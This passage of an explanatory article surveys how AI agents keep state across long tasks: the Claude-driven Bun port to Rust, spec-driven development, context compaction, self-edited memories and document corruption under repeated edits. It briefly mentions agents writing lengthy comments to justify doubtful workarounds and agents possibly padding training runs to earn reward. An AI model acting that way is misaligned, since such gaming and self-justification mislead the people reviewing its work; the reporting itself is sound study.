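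Sumner did follow Fowler's approach in one respect. When Claude produced bad code, he tried to fix the process that generated it instead of editing the code by hand. For example, some agents were writing long comments to justify doubtful workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Even with these controls, the new version broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. Most of these bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked an assumption also added a file to a list that Bun's development server needed. Zig ran that line in every build, but the Rust compiler removed it from release builds. Automatic reloading therefore stopped working for some projects, though it still worked in the developers'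 test builds.

Another error came from a placeholder. Claude had used 64 where the Zig code used 2,048 and had left a note to replace it later. This reduced how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit.

Two versions of a program can pass more than a million checks and still differ in ways that users notice, even when the model can read the original. The overall result was still good. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in presenting the project favourably.

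The port is strong evidence that replacing a large program has become affordable, but much weaker evidence for regenerating one from a specification. Bun would have failed Fowler's deletion test, because Sumner relied on the old code to produce and judge the new version. He didn't try to rebuild Bun from its documentation and tests alone.

### Whether a complete specification saves any work

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), Haskell programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably will turn into code, or something very close to it, so writing it takes as much thought as programming.

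Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, OpenAI's system for assigning coding agents to the open tasks on a project board. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, describe it as technically just a specification file that other people's agents can use to build their own versions. Gonzalez points out that the file contains lists of database fields, formulas and passages of pseudocode. It is already a sixth as long as the program OpenAI supplies with it.

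When she asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the system still made no progress on a test task of creating an empty code repository. This was one attempt in March 2026, and a newer model might do better. Her other example doesn't depend on the model. The data format YAML has a very detailed specification and conformance tests, but most programs that read YAML still don't fully follow the specification.

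Wayne answers that a specification describes a set of programs, while code is one member of that set. The two differ as long as the set has more than one member. In *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026), Fowler accepts this and adds that a specification may contain code. For example, the test `decode(encode(x)) == x` requires that any data a program encodes decode to the original. Every future version must pass this test, but each can use a different encoding.

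According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI also used the variation between versions to expose ambiguities in Symphony's specification, by having Codex build Symphony in five additional languages. The booking agent could similarly generate several versions of the delivery program and compare their lists. If the lists were in different orders, the owner could decide whether order mattered before the driver saw one. The comparison would reveal only differences that appeared on the dates the agent tried.

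Böckeler's criticism draws on experience with *model-driven development*, an earlier method in which developers described a program in diagrams or a specialised language and a conventional code generator turned the description into code. She says it never caught on for business software because it involved too much extra work and too many restrictions. Language models remove some of that burden, since they accept ordinary prose and need no custom generator. But the old generators were predictable, and software could help developers check that a formal description was valid and complete. Böckeler worries that developers who treat specifications as the source could end up with both the inflexibility of the older method and the unpredictability of language models.

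She also found the new tools cumbersome. When she asked Amazon's Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced 4 "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria, and she would rather have reviewed the code. She tried these tools in September 2025, so current versions may work better. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, rejects the related criticism that spec-driven development means designing everything in advance. *the spec driven development triangle* (2026), Breunig's account of publishing a software library that contained no code, likewise describes a feedback loop in which developers must keep the specification, tests and code consistent with each other.

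Fowler argues that model-driven development failed because developers had to maintain both a description and the code. Under pressure, they updated the code, because that was what ran, and let the description fall behind. In *The Specification Is Not a Document* (2026), he proposes that language models gather most of the specification from incident reports, code reviews and other records of ordinary work. People would then approve only the statements that future versions must satisfy. He gives no results from a team that has tried this.

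The hardest knowledge to gather may be what only the old code contains. In *The Implementation Remembers* (2026), Fowler warns that mature programs are full of odd-looking details, such as a 17-second timeout, that someone added after a failure and nobody explained. A model that tidies up the code may remove them. Fowler recommends that teams record the requirement behind each detail. For instance, if a strange database instruction exists to keep a query fast, the specification should state how fast the query must be, so that the next version can achieve that speed another way. If teams don't feed such lessons back, he writes, "regeneration becomes amnesia". He concedes that he has not seen a substantial production system that can reliably regenerate any part of itself from outside records without meaningful loss.

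Once the knowledge is gathered, someone still has to decide which of it is binding. Fowler imagines a company where the cancellation period is 30 days according to the product team, 14 according to the lawyers, 45 in the software, and 60 in a support document for customers with a particular contract. A model can find all four numbers and record where each came from, but someone with authority over the policy has to choose one before an agent can regenerate the cancellation code.

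## The case for letting the agent condense its own record

The weakness of both a terms file and a specification is that someone has to decide in advance what belongs in them. An owner who rejects automatic refunds on day 9 may not think the remark worth writing down. Supporters of the third view would let the model choose what to keep. As the agent works, it would carry its own state forward in a long context, summaries of older text, notes it edits, or a trained memory. On day 20 the booking agent would know about the 14-day refund window because it had kept that line in every summary since day 1, not because the harness made it open a file.

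Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come close to stating the principle in *Agentic Context Engineering*, where they argue that language models, unlike people, often work better from long, detailed material than from concise summaries. They therefore recommend that designers preserve the detail and let the model decide what matters when it uses the material. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REMORY*, likewise don't assume that anyone can list in advance what an agent will need beyond its summary.

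A stronger version of the view is that better models will make rigid stores unnecessary. Anthropic's harnesses partly support this. The company dropped its fixed stages of work when it moved to Opus 4.6, but it still kept shared state in files.

### Keeping everything in the context

The simplest way for an agent to carry its own state is to condense nothing, but *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) found that agents doing this completed fewer tasks as they had more to read. The benchmark used 15 tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails, and increased the reading material from 8,000 tokens to 256,000 while keeping the instructions the same. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks at the shortest length, 34.0% at 128,000 tokens and 14.7% at the longest. Its context window held only 200,000 tokens, so it could not keep everything at the longest setting,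 but Gemini 3 Flash, with a window of about a million, also fell from 64.0% to 17.3%.

Some of the agents gave up too early. One stopped after finding no qualifying products among the first 100 in a shop that had more than 200. A different agent correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. An agent can therefore corrupt a figure even without compaction, by producing it again instead of copying it.

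Zeng and colleagues also tried several ways of relieving the pressure at 128,000 tokens. These are some of the success rates:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| With compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| With note files that the agent maintains | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| With tool calls made through code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

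Each figure comes from 75 runs, so compaction changed each model's score by only two tasks, up or down. The note files helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 but not DeepSeek, which fits the prediction that stronger models will manage their own records better. Calling tools through code, which keeps bulky intermediate results out of the context, did at least as well as the notes for all three. These models date from late 2025, and current ones may handle long contexts better.

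### How compaction works

Compaction has become a routine part of long tasks. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI offer it as a command, and many harnesses start it automatically. The version below comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts OpenClaw's method for its experiments.

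1. After each action, the harness adds the action and its result to the context and measures the length. If the total exceeds a set budget, compaction begins.
2. A model writes a summary under fixed headings: the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. Its instructions tell it to preserve exact file paths, function names and error messages.
3. The harness replaces the older text with the summary. It keeps the most recent exchange word for word.
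4. The agent continues from there. New actions and results build up after the summary until the context exceeds the budget again.

Let $z_t$ be the context before step $t$, and let $\bar z_{t+1}$ be the same context with the latest action and result added. If $B$ is the budget and $C$ is the compactor, the model that writes the summary, then

$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar z_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}| \le B, \\ C(\bar z_{t+1}; B) & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}| > B. \end{cases}$$

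Importantly, $C$ works on its own earlier output. At the second compaction, the original text behind the first summary has already left the context. OpenClaw's instructions for later rounds require the model to preserve everything in the previous summary but also allow it to remove anything no longer relevant.

Suppose the booking agent's first summary lists "refund window: 14 days" among its key decisions. After a week with no refund requests, a later round might shorten this to "standard refund terms agreed", and every compaction after that would start from the shorter line. If each round independently keeps the number with probability $p$, the number remains after $n$ rounds with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.98$, that is about 67% after 20 rounds. Real rounds are not independent, because a line in a prominent place may be kept every time. But once the number is lost, no later summary can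 restore it unless the agent finds it again elsewhere.

### Lower performance even when the agent can look things up

Compaction can cause problems besides lost information. In August 2026, Min and colleagues tested it in AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated applications for payments, music, phone contacts and other everyday tasks. An agent that forgets a phone number in AppWorld can query the contacts again, so losing information to compaction should do little harm there.

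They first ran 147 tasks at several context budgets, using the open model MiniMax-M3 as both agent and compactor. They compared summaries with plain truncation, which drops the oldest turns. With budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, truncation did as well as the summaries or slightly better. Summaries did better only at the tightest budget, with a pass rate of 72.8% compared with 42.2% for truncation. Both methods did worse than an agent with its full history, and summaries hurt performance more on tasks that took more steps.

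A second test used 168 other tasks, a budget of 4,096 tokens and two runs per task. It also included a second model and a set of improved summary instructions:

| | MiniMax-M3, average pass rate | MiniMax-M3, passed both runs | Kimi-K2.7-Code, average pass rate | Kimi-K2.7-Code, passed both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 73.8% |
| Newest turns only | 63.7% | 53.0% | 58.3% | 47.0% |
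| OpenClaw's summaries | 71.4% | 59.5% | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Summaries with improved instructions | 77.1% | 67.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% |

With OpenClaw's summaries, MiniMax-M3 still solved 83.3% of the tasks at least once in two attempts but only 59.5% both times, so part of the damage was to its reliability. Kimi did worse with OpenClaw's summaries than when the harness deleted its older history.

To find out why, Min and colleagues looked at what the agent did just after compaction. In one test, they stopped runs at the point where the agent had ended the task and resampled its next action under different contexts. The agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with a summary and a 2,000-token budget, compared with 77.2% with truncated history and 66.6% with full history. Agents working from summaries more often carried on after the work was done.

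They also measured how far the agent's choice of next action moved from its choice with full history, where 0 means no difference. The distance was 0.149 when the latest interactions stayed in the context word for word behind an older summary, 0.233 when the compactor folded them into a new summary, and 0.289 when the harness left them out. Compared with keeping the latest interactions word for word, summarising them therefore increased the distance more than half as much as leaving them out did.

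Finally, at each of 590 compaction points, they restarted the agent from the same state with and without the new summary. The summary produced about 11 extra blocked or failed actions per 100 at the first step. Repeated queries rose at the second step, as though the agent were rebuilding what it had known. The experiments don't settle whether the summaries omitted information, distorted it, or contained it in a form the agent failed to use.

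The improved instructions in the table came from a method called TRACE, which uses the same restarts to score summaries. Let $G$ be the number of failed or repeated actions in the few steps after a compaction point. The cost of a summary $s$ is

$$\Delta G(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{summary } s] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{history before compaction}].$$

At each of 12 compaction points, TRACE generated three summaries and kept the best and the worst. A model compared the pairs and proposed five new sets of instructions, and Min and colleagues chose the set that gave the most consistent results on separate tasks. With those instructions, Kimi did slightly better than it had with its full history. This is good evidence for the third view, because the only change was in how the model condensed its record. However, the new instructions also describe how AppWorld's applications work, so some of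 the gain may not carry over to other jobs.

The instructions are also hard to apply to commitments. The compactor is supposed to drop any fact that won't change what a later step does, but on day 3 it can't predict that a customer will ask for a refund on day 20. If it drops the refund window, the agent may not be able to look it up in an application, as it could a phone number in AppWorld.

Compaction can also fail for mechanical reasons. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to use a computer's command line by rewarding it for completed tasks. In one training campaign, the requested summary length did not fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had finished, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limits.

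This was a fault in the harness, so it isn't evidence of how well models summarise. A team could easily miss such a fault, because the run kept going and producing rewards. The extra turns could also have meant that agents were doing more useful work, or padding their runs to earn reward. Yang and colleagues point out that a penalty for long runs would have left the memory problem in place. Their evaluations of the finished model also used compaction, and the model solved 64.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 43.8% for the model they started with.

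### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

A compactor has to predict what the agent will need, and an ordinary harness never tests the prediction. Once the summary replaces the history, the agent will act consistently with the summary even if the summary is wrong.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes real runs in which a faulty summary caused the agent to fail. One agent had three candidate answers to a web-search question: Tom, Declan and Brian. Its summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, so the agent never finished checking Tom, the correct answer. Another agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in a second. Its summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. About 90% of the failures identified in the paper were omissions like the first example.

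Their system, Slipstream, tests each summary before the agent has to rely on it:

1. When the context reaches the limit, the compactor starts writing a summary, but the agent continues to work from the full history.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps, without having seen it.
3. A judge, which by default is the agent's own model with different instructions, compares the summary with those steps. It checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used and whether it supports the same plan.
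4. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the harness adopts it together with the new steps. Otherwise the harness repairs the missing or incorrect parts first.

In Tom's case, the agent would have kept checking Tom while the compactor worked, and the judge could have noticed that the summary didn't mention him.

Slipstream improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of model, task type and context limit tested, by 1.3 to 8.8 points. The largest gain came from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which fixed 30.8% of a set of software bugs, up from 22.0%. Total running time fell by between 11.3% and 39.7%, because the agent no longer had to wait for summaries. Running the two processes in parallel without the judge kept most of the time savings but left accuracy close to that of ordinary compaction, so the judge's check produced the accuracy gain. Smaller judges kept most of the benefit.

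The method depends on errors showing up quickly. On web searches, 97% of the errors that compaction caused first appeared in the agent's next step. On coding tasks, 60% did, and 88% appeared within three steps. An error caused by losing a commitment may take longer to appear. If the booking agent compacts its context on day 8 while it is updating the catalogue, its next three steps will probably have nothing to do with refunds. Those steps would give the judge no grounds to reject a summary that omitted the 14-day window.

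### Adding trained memory to a summary

REMORY leaves the text summary unchanged and adds up to 4,096 *soft tokens* after it. The model converts each ordinary token into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft token is a list of numbers that a separate network produces directly, so it doesn't correspond to any word. Soft tokens can carry information that would be awkward to put into a short text, but nobody can read them.

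At each compaction, the memory network takes the history $H$ and the new summary $S$ and produces the soft tokens $M$. Xia and colleagues trained it in two stages while leaving the agent's own model unchanged. They first taught the network to preserve a passage well enough for the model to repeat it. They then gave the model either the full history or the combination of $S$ and $M$, and adjusted the network to bring the model's predictions in the two cases closer together. For each token in a response, the training reduces

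$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p\big),$$

where $p$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token with the full history, $q$ gives them with the summary and soft tokens, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The summary is already in place during the second stage, so the network mainly learns to supply what the summary lacks.

They tested the result on SummHay, in which a model has to extract insights from a large collection of documents and cite where each one came from. The joint score combines the two:

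| What Qwen3.8-27B received | Average input length | Citation score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the documents | 96,872 | 56.60 | 43.41 |
| A summary | 1,393 | 56.98 | 39.84 |
| A summary and soft tokens | 5,024 | 61.03 | 43.39 |

A longer text summary, given the same extra space as the soft tokens, had a joint score of 39.78, so the gain from soft tokens didn't come from length alone. Most of the gain came from better citations, which suggests that the soft tokens helped preserve information about which document supported which claim. The test had only 92 questions, and the 95% interval for the improvement in the joint score runs from 0.74 to 6.21 points.

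On four sets of agent tasks, soft tokens raised scores by 3.0 to 9.8 points. The biggest improvement was on business workflows, where Qwen3.8-27B went from 35.5 to 45.3 over five runs. Xia and colleagues ran the web research and command-line tasks with two different models, once per set-up. On those tasks, the agents received identical results from the same tool 18% to 30% less often and encountered 25% to 50% fewer errors. Min and colleagues found the same kinds of waste after ordinary compaction.

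These results are promising for the idea that models can learn to carry their own state. But the agents in these four tests could still fetch their exact history from an archive, with or without soft tokens, so the experiments don't show that trained memory can replace a store. Trained memory would also be hard to audit. The owner of the booking business could open a terms file and see "14 days", but could only find out what the soft tokens contained by asking the agent, and its answer would also be generated text.

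### Records that the agent edits

Compaction produces a record for one run, but an agent can also keep notes and improve them over many tasks. In *LLM Wiki* (April 2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed doing this for whole collections of documents.

Most people who use language models with documents rely on *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches the files for passages relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer from them. Karpathy complains that nothing accumulates. If answering a question requires combining five documents, the model has to find and combine them again the next time someone asks.

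In the LLM Wiki, the model does this work when a document arrives. It reads the new source, updates the relevant pages in a set of linked text files, and notes any contradictions with their existing content. It also keeps an index and a dated log. The original sources stay unchanged in a separate folder, and another file contains instructions for organising the wiki. From time to time, the model checks the pages for problems.

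The booking agent could use such a wiki for its suppliers. When a manufacturer sent a new maintenance schedule, the agent would update its pages on that manufacturer's generators and on repair costs. The next time someone asked whether to replace an old generator, the agent could start from those pages instead of a year of invoices and emails.

Karpathy published the proposal, without measurements, as an idea for people to paste into their own agents. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, Newton, a technology journalist, describes his version, which is built around the subjects he covers. His experience shows that such a wiki can be useful to one careful owner, but not how accurate it remains after hundreds of updates.

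Zhang and colleagues studied agents that build up a *playbook*, a document of advice drawn from their own successes and failures. They found a serious danger in having the model rewrite its whole memory after each task, as an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, does. In a trial on AppWorld, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by the 60th update, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no playbook.

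Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. It differs from the gradual loss that $p^n$ describes, because a single rewrite destroyed more than 99% of the text. They observed it in one case study, but any system that lets a model rewrite its entire record at once runs the same risk.

The proposed remedy, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), stores the playbook as a list of separate entries, so the model never has to write out the whole document. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often the agent has found it helpful or harmful. After a task, one model call draws lessons from what happened and another turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the list and merges near-duplicates.

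Suppose entry 17 of the booking agent's playbook reads "The courier does not deliver to the islands on Saturdays". When the agent learns that the courier also needs a day's notice for heavy items, ACE adds entry 18. Entry 17 stays exactly as it was because no model has to write it out again.

On AppWorld's standard test tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 63.7% without a playbook, 67.3% with a version of ACE that lacked itemised updates, and 76.2% with the full version. Most of the improvement therefore came from the itemised updates, which leave old entries alone. This protection comes from the first view, although the model still selects what to record. Separate experiments measure how much a model damages an ordinary document when editing it.

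### Errors that feed on themselves

One objection to self-written records is that mistakes will accumulate. If the agent misreads a supplier's email and writes "deposits are non-refundable" in its notes, it will later read the line as fact. It may then refuse a refund and record the refusal as normal practice, which would make the original mistake look better supported.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this in tests on financial documents. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% at labeling items in company reports without a playbook. When it used ACE to update a playbook as it worked, it scored 76.7% if it could see the correct answer after each attempt, but only 67.3% if it could not. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, it scored 74.2% and 68.3% respectively. Without reliable feedback, the model filled its playbooks with misleading advice and did worse than it had with no playbook.

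The damage is not inevitable, though. On a set of financial calculations, ACE raised the score from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also sabotaged the playbook for the labelling task by having a model write harmful lessons. Accuracy was 76.1% when the model did this at every fifth update, compared with 78.3% with no sabotage. It fell below that of an agent with no playbook only when every update was sabotaged.

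Supporters of self-written records can answer the objection with source links and regular checks. Each line in the supplier notes would link to the email or contract behind it, and the agent would reread those sources and correct any line that disagreed with them. Karpathy's arrangement makes this possible because the model may rewrite the wiki but not the originals. If a page became unreliable, the agent could discard it and compile another from the originals. The same checks could also find notes that have gone out of date.

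This answer is convincing for facts with a source outside the notes. A check may still miss an error if the same model misreads the same email twice, and the agent may act on a mistake before the next check. But the evidence remains available, so a person or a better model can correct the record later.

The only source for a commitment may be the moment when the agent made it. The booking agent can check its page on delivery charges against the courier's price list, but to check "refund window: 14 days", it needs the terms that customers accepted or an unaltered log entry from day 1. If its own summaries are the only record, it can only compare them with one another, and it will miss a wrong number that appears in all of them.

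## How much is lost when a model rewrites a document

The booking agent rewrites documents as well as summaries. Over a month it might reorganise the price list, merge two supplier contracts and add a clause to the rental terms. If it retypes a whole document to change part of it, any mistake it makes, even in a line it didn't need to change, will be in the text it starts from at the next edit.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research measure this damage with a benchmark, DELEGATE-52. It covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and Python code. Each of its 310 work environments, about six for each kind, contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't require.

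### Ten round trips

Writing out a correct answer for every edit would take too long, so Laban and colleagues used edits that a second instruction can undo. One environment contains the accounts of a non-profit organisation, and a round trip on it works like this:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. It doesn't see the original ledger, and nothing tells it that it is undoing an earlier edit.
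3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original and gives it a score out of 100.
4. The merged ledger, with any errors it now contains, goes into the next round trip, which usually involves a different edit.

Let $M$ be the model and $d_0$ the original document. If $a_i$ is the instruction in round trip $i$ and $b_i$ is the instruction that reverses it, then

$$d_i = M\big(M(d_{i-1};\, a_i);\, b_i\big),$$

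and the score compares $d_i$ with $d_0$. A perfect model would score 100 every time.

Each kind of document has its own scoring program. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits, without tools. These are some of the average scores:

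| | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after the first round trip but finished nearly 16 points apart, so a short test would have missed the difference.

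A model could score well on such a test by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had another model review 12,409 edits. It found that the models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, but had done only part of it in about one in six. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving Python files essentially without loss. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a kind of document if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level for only 11 of the 52 kinds. In a separate analysis, GPT 5.2 preserved repetitive and highly structured files best and ordinary prose worst.

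Longer documents also lost more. In a test on five kinds of document, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits when the documents were about 1,000 tokens long, but 59.9 when they were about 10,000. The booking agent's one-page terms file would therefore be safer to rewrite than its full equipment catalogue.

### Why the losses don't multiply evenly

The simplest prediction assumes, like the formula for repeated compaction, that every round trip keeps the same share $q$ of what is left, so ten round trips keep $q^{10}$. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after the first round trip, which predicts a final score of 72.2 ($0.968^{10} = 0.722$), but it scored 80.9. The same formula predicts 55.6 for GPT 5.4, which scored 71.5.

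Most of the loss came from a few bad round trips. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures accounted for 81% to 86% of all losses in the three strongest models. A typical document came through some round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one.

These failures allow a second test of independence. If a model has a probability $c$ of a critical failure in each round trip, and failures are independent across round trips, the probability of at least one critical failure in ten round trips is $1-(1-c)^{10}$. Based on the first round trip, $c$ is 6.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.9% for GPT 5.4.

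| | Final score, predicted | Final score, measured | Runs with a critical failure, predicted | Runs with a critical failure, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.2 | 80.9 | 48.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.0 | 73.1 | 77.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 55.6 | 71.5 | 77.6% | 55.2% |

Both predictions are too pessimistic, so errors in successive round trips can't be independent events with a constant probability.

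One likely reason is that some documents and edits are much harder than others. Suppose half the documents survive every edit intact, while the other half keep 88.6% of their content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten, the easy half is still at 100 and the hard half is at about 30, for an average of 65. The formula gives 56 because it applies the average loss to every document.

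Repetition is another reason, because most environments had fewer than ten editing tasks and the later round trips repeated earlier ones. Laban and colleagues tested this on one environment for each of 50 kinds of document. GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated the same edit ten times, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied. A model seems to do most of its damage the first time it makes a particular kind of edit.

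Losses slowed but did not stop. In a run of 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after the first 20 to 58.7 at the end. The formula would have given a score of about 5.

The owner of the booking business can't judge the practical risk from the average. If the agent has updated prices in the catalogue five times without a mistake, the sixth update will probably be fine too, but that record is a poor guide to how the agent will do when first asked to reorganise the catalogue by supplier.

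Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the losses in the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest came from content that was present but wrong. An owner might notice that a catalogue was missing a page, but could easily overlook a generator listed at £85 a day instead of £58.

### What the model has to retype

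Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them a basic harness that could read, write and delete files and run Python. This is unexpected, because an agent that can change one line doesn't need to retype the others. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without, while GPT 4.1 scored 40.4 with tools and 49.5 without.

The harness had no search-and-replace tool, and the models often wrote out whole files, as they had before. GPT 4.1 did this 75% of the time and used only code 10% of the time, while GPT 5.4 wrote out whole files 49% of the time and used only code 45% of the time. The agents also processed two to almost five times as much input text.

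Whole-file writing can't be the full explanation, since GPT 5.4 used code for nearly half its edits and still gained nothing. Laban and colleagues deliberately left out tasks a short program could complete. An agent splitting a ledger by type of expense, for instance, has to understand each entry before code can move it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about small changes, where targeted editing can help most.

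Suppose the owner wants a 21-day refund window for new bookings, and the agent has to change one sentence in 2,000 words of rental terms. It could do so in several ways:

| Method | What the model types | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | All 2,000 words | A sentence elsewhere changes |
| Search and replace | The old sentence, exactly, and the new one | The old sentence doesn't match, or matches in two places |
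| Patch | The position, some neighbouring lines, the old line and the new one | The position or a neighbouring line is wrong |
| Code | A short program that makes the change | The program changes too much or too little |

With the last three, ordinary software copies the rest of the file, as it does when an agent passes a document by reference.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, describe all such formats with one equation. If $C$ is the old file and $C'$ the new one, then

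$$\mathrm{Patch}\big(C,\ \mathrm{Diff}(C, C')\big) = C'.$$

The model writes the *diff*, a description of the change, and software applies it to the old file. A whole-file rewrite is the special case in which the diff is simply $C'$. Cheng and colleagues trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to use each format and tested it on five sets of programming tasks:

| Format | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
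|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% |
| Patch with line numbers only | 14.1% |
| Patch with line numbers and three neighbouring lines | 33.2% |
| Patch located by matching text | 54.4% |
| Replacement of whole functions, located by matching text | 57.3% |

Models are bad at counting lines, and numbering the input lines helped only partly. Disconnected fragments of code are also unnatural for models to generate, which is why replacing a complete function worked better. When Cheng and colleagues trained models to choose the shorter of a function replacement and a whole-file rewrite, accuracy stayed level with whole-file output, and time and cost fell by over 30% on long files. These tests only measured whether the program worked, so a whole-file rewrite that also altered a comment or a message to the user could still have passed.

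Larger models make similar mistakes with patches. In one example from *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), git rejected a patch by Kimi K2.7-Code because the model had added a blank line while retyping the neighbouring code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes correct changes that failed because the model had miscounted the lines, an error the harness could fix by recounting them. *SWE-Tester* (2026) avoids the problem by using search and replace.

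A refused patch leaves the file intact, and the harness can request another. An incorrect edit that gets applied is worse. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that a model may insert a second copy of the code just above the place it is editing. *AiXapply* (2026), which trains models to write out a full file with an edit merged in, lists unintended changes outside the edited region among its six types of failure.

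*Reviser* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of editing with rewriting. It trained very small models on the same data to do one or the other. The editors did better overall on CoEdIT, a set of writing tasks, and matched the reference answer exactly about twice as often. Their advantage came from tasks that required removing biased wording, where the rewriters changed text they should have kept. On these tasks, the larger rewriter scored 57.2 and the larger editor 68.7, but returning the text unchanged would have scored 69.1. The rewriters were better at correcting grammar, which can require changes throughout a sentence.

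A patch format does not guarantee a small change. *Refine After Generation* (2026) examined 28 systems that fix software bugs and found that every one changed more lines than the human fix, with a median excess of 122%. The output format made little difference.

### Spotting a change inside a rewrite

Small edits are also easier to review. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) asked four models to judge passages in which a change had altered the meaning. That change was either the only one or part of a broader rewrite. The models wrongly approved the rewrites between 23 and 60 percentage points more often. DeepSeek, for example, rejected a change from "often" to "always" in "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". When the same change appeared in a rewrite, DeepSeek mentioned it, called it minor and approved the passage.

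A checklist reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. With it, three of the judges approved at most one altered passage each, though Gemma still approved 19 of 80. So a harness that has one model review another's work would do well to show the reviewer only the changed lines and tell it what to look for.

### A stress test of older models

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responded to the debate about the paper by calling DELEGATE-52 a stress test. The benchmark measures how well content survives repeated editing with little human checking. It doesn't measure a model's overall ability, task completion or user satisfaction. Microsoft also says that the simple harness doesn't represent commercial systems, which can add verification and specialised tools. That is a fair point, but Microsoft, which sells such systems, gives no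 figures for how much those additions help.

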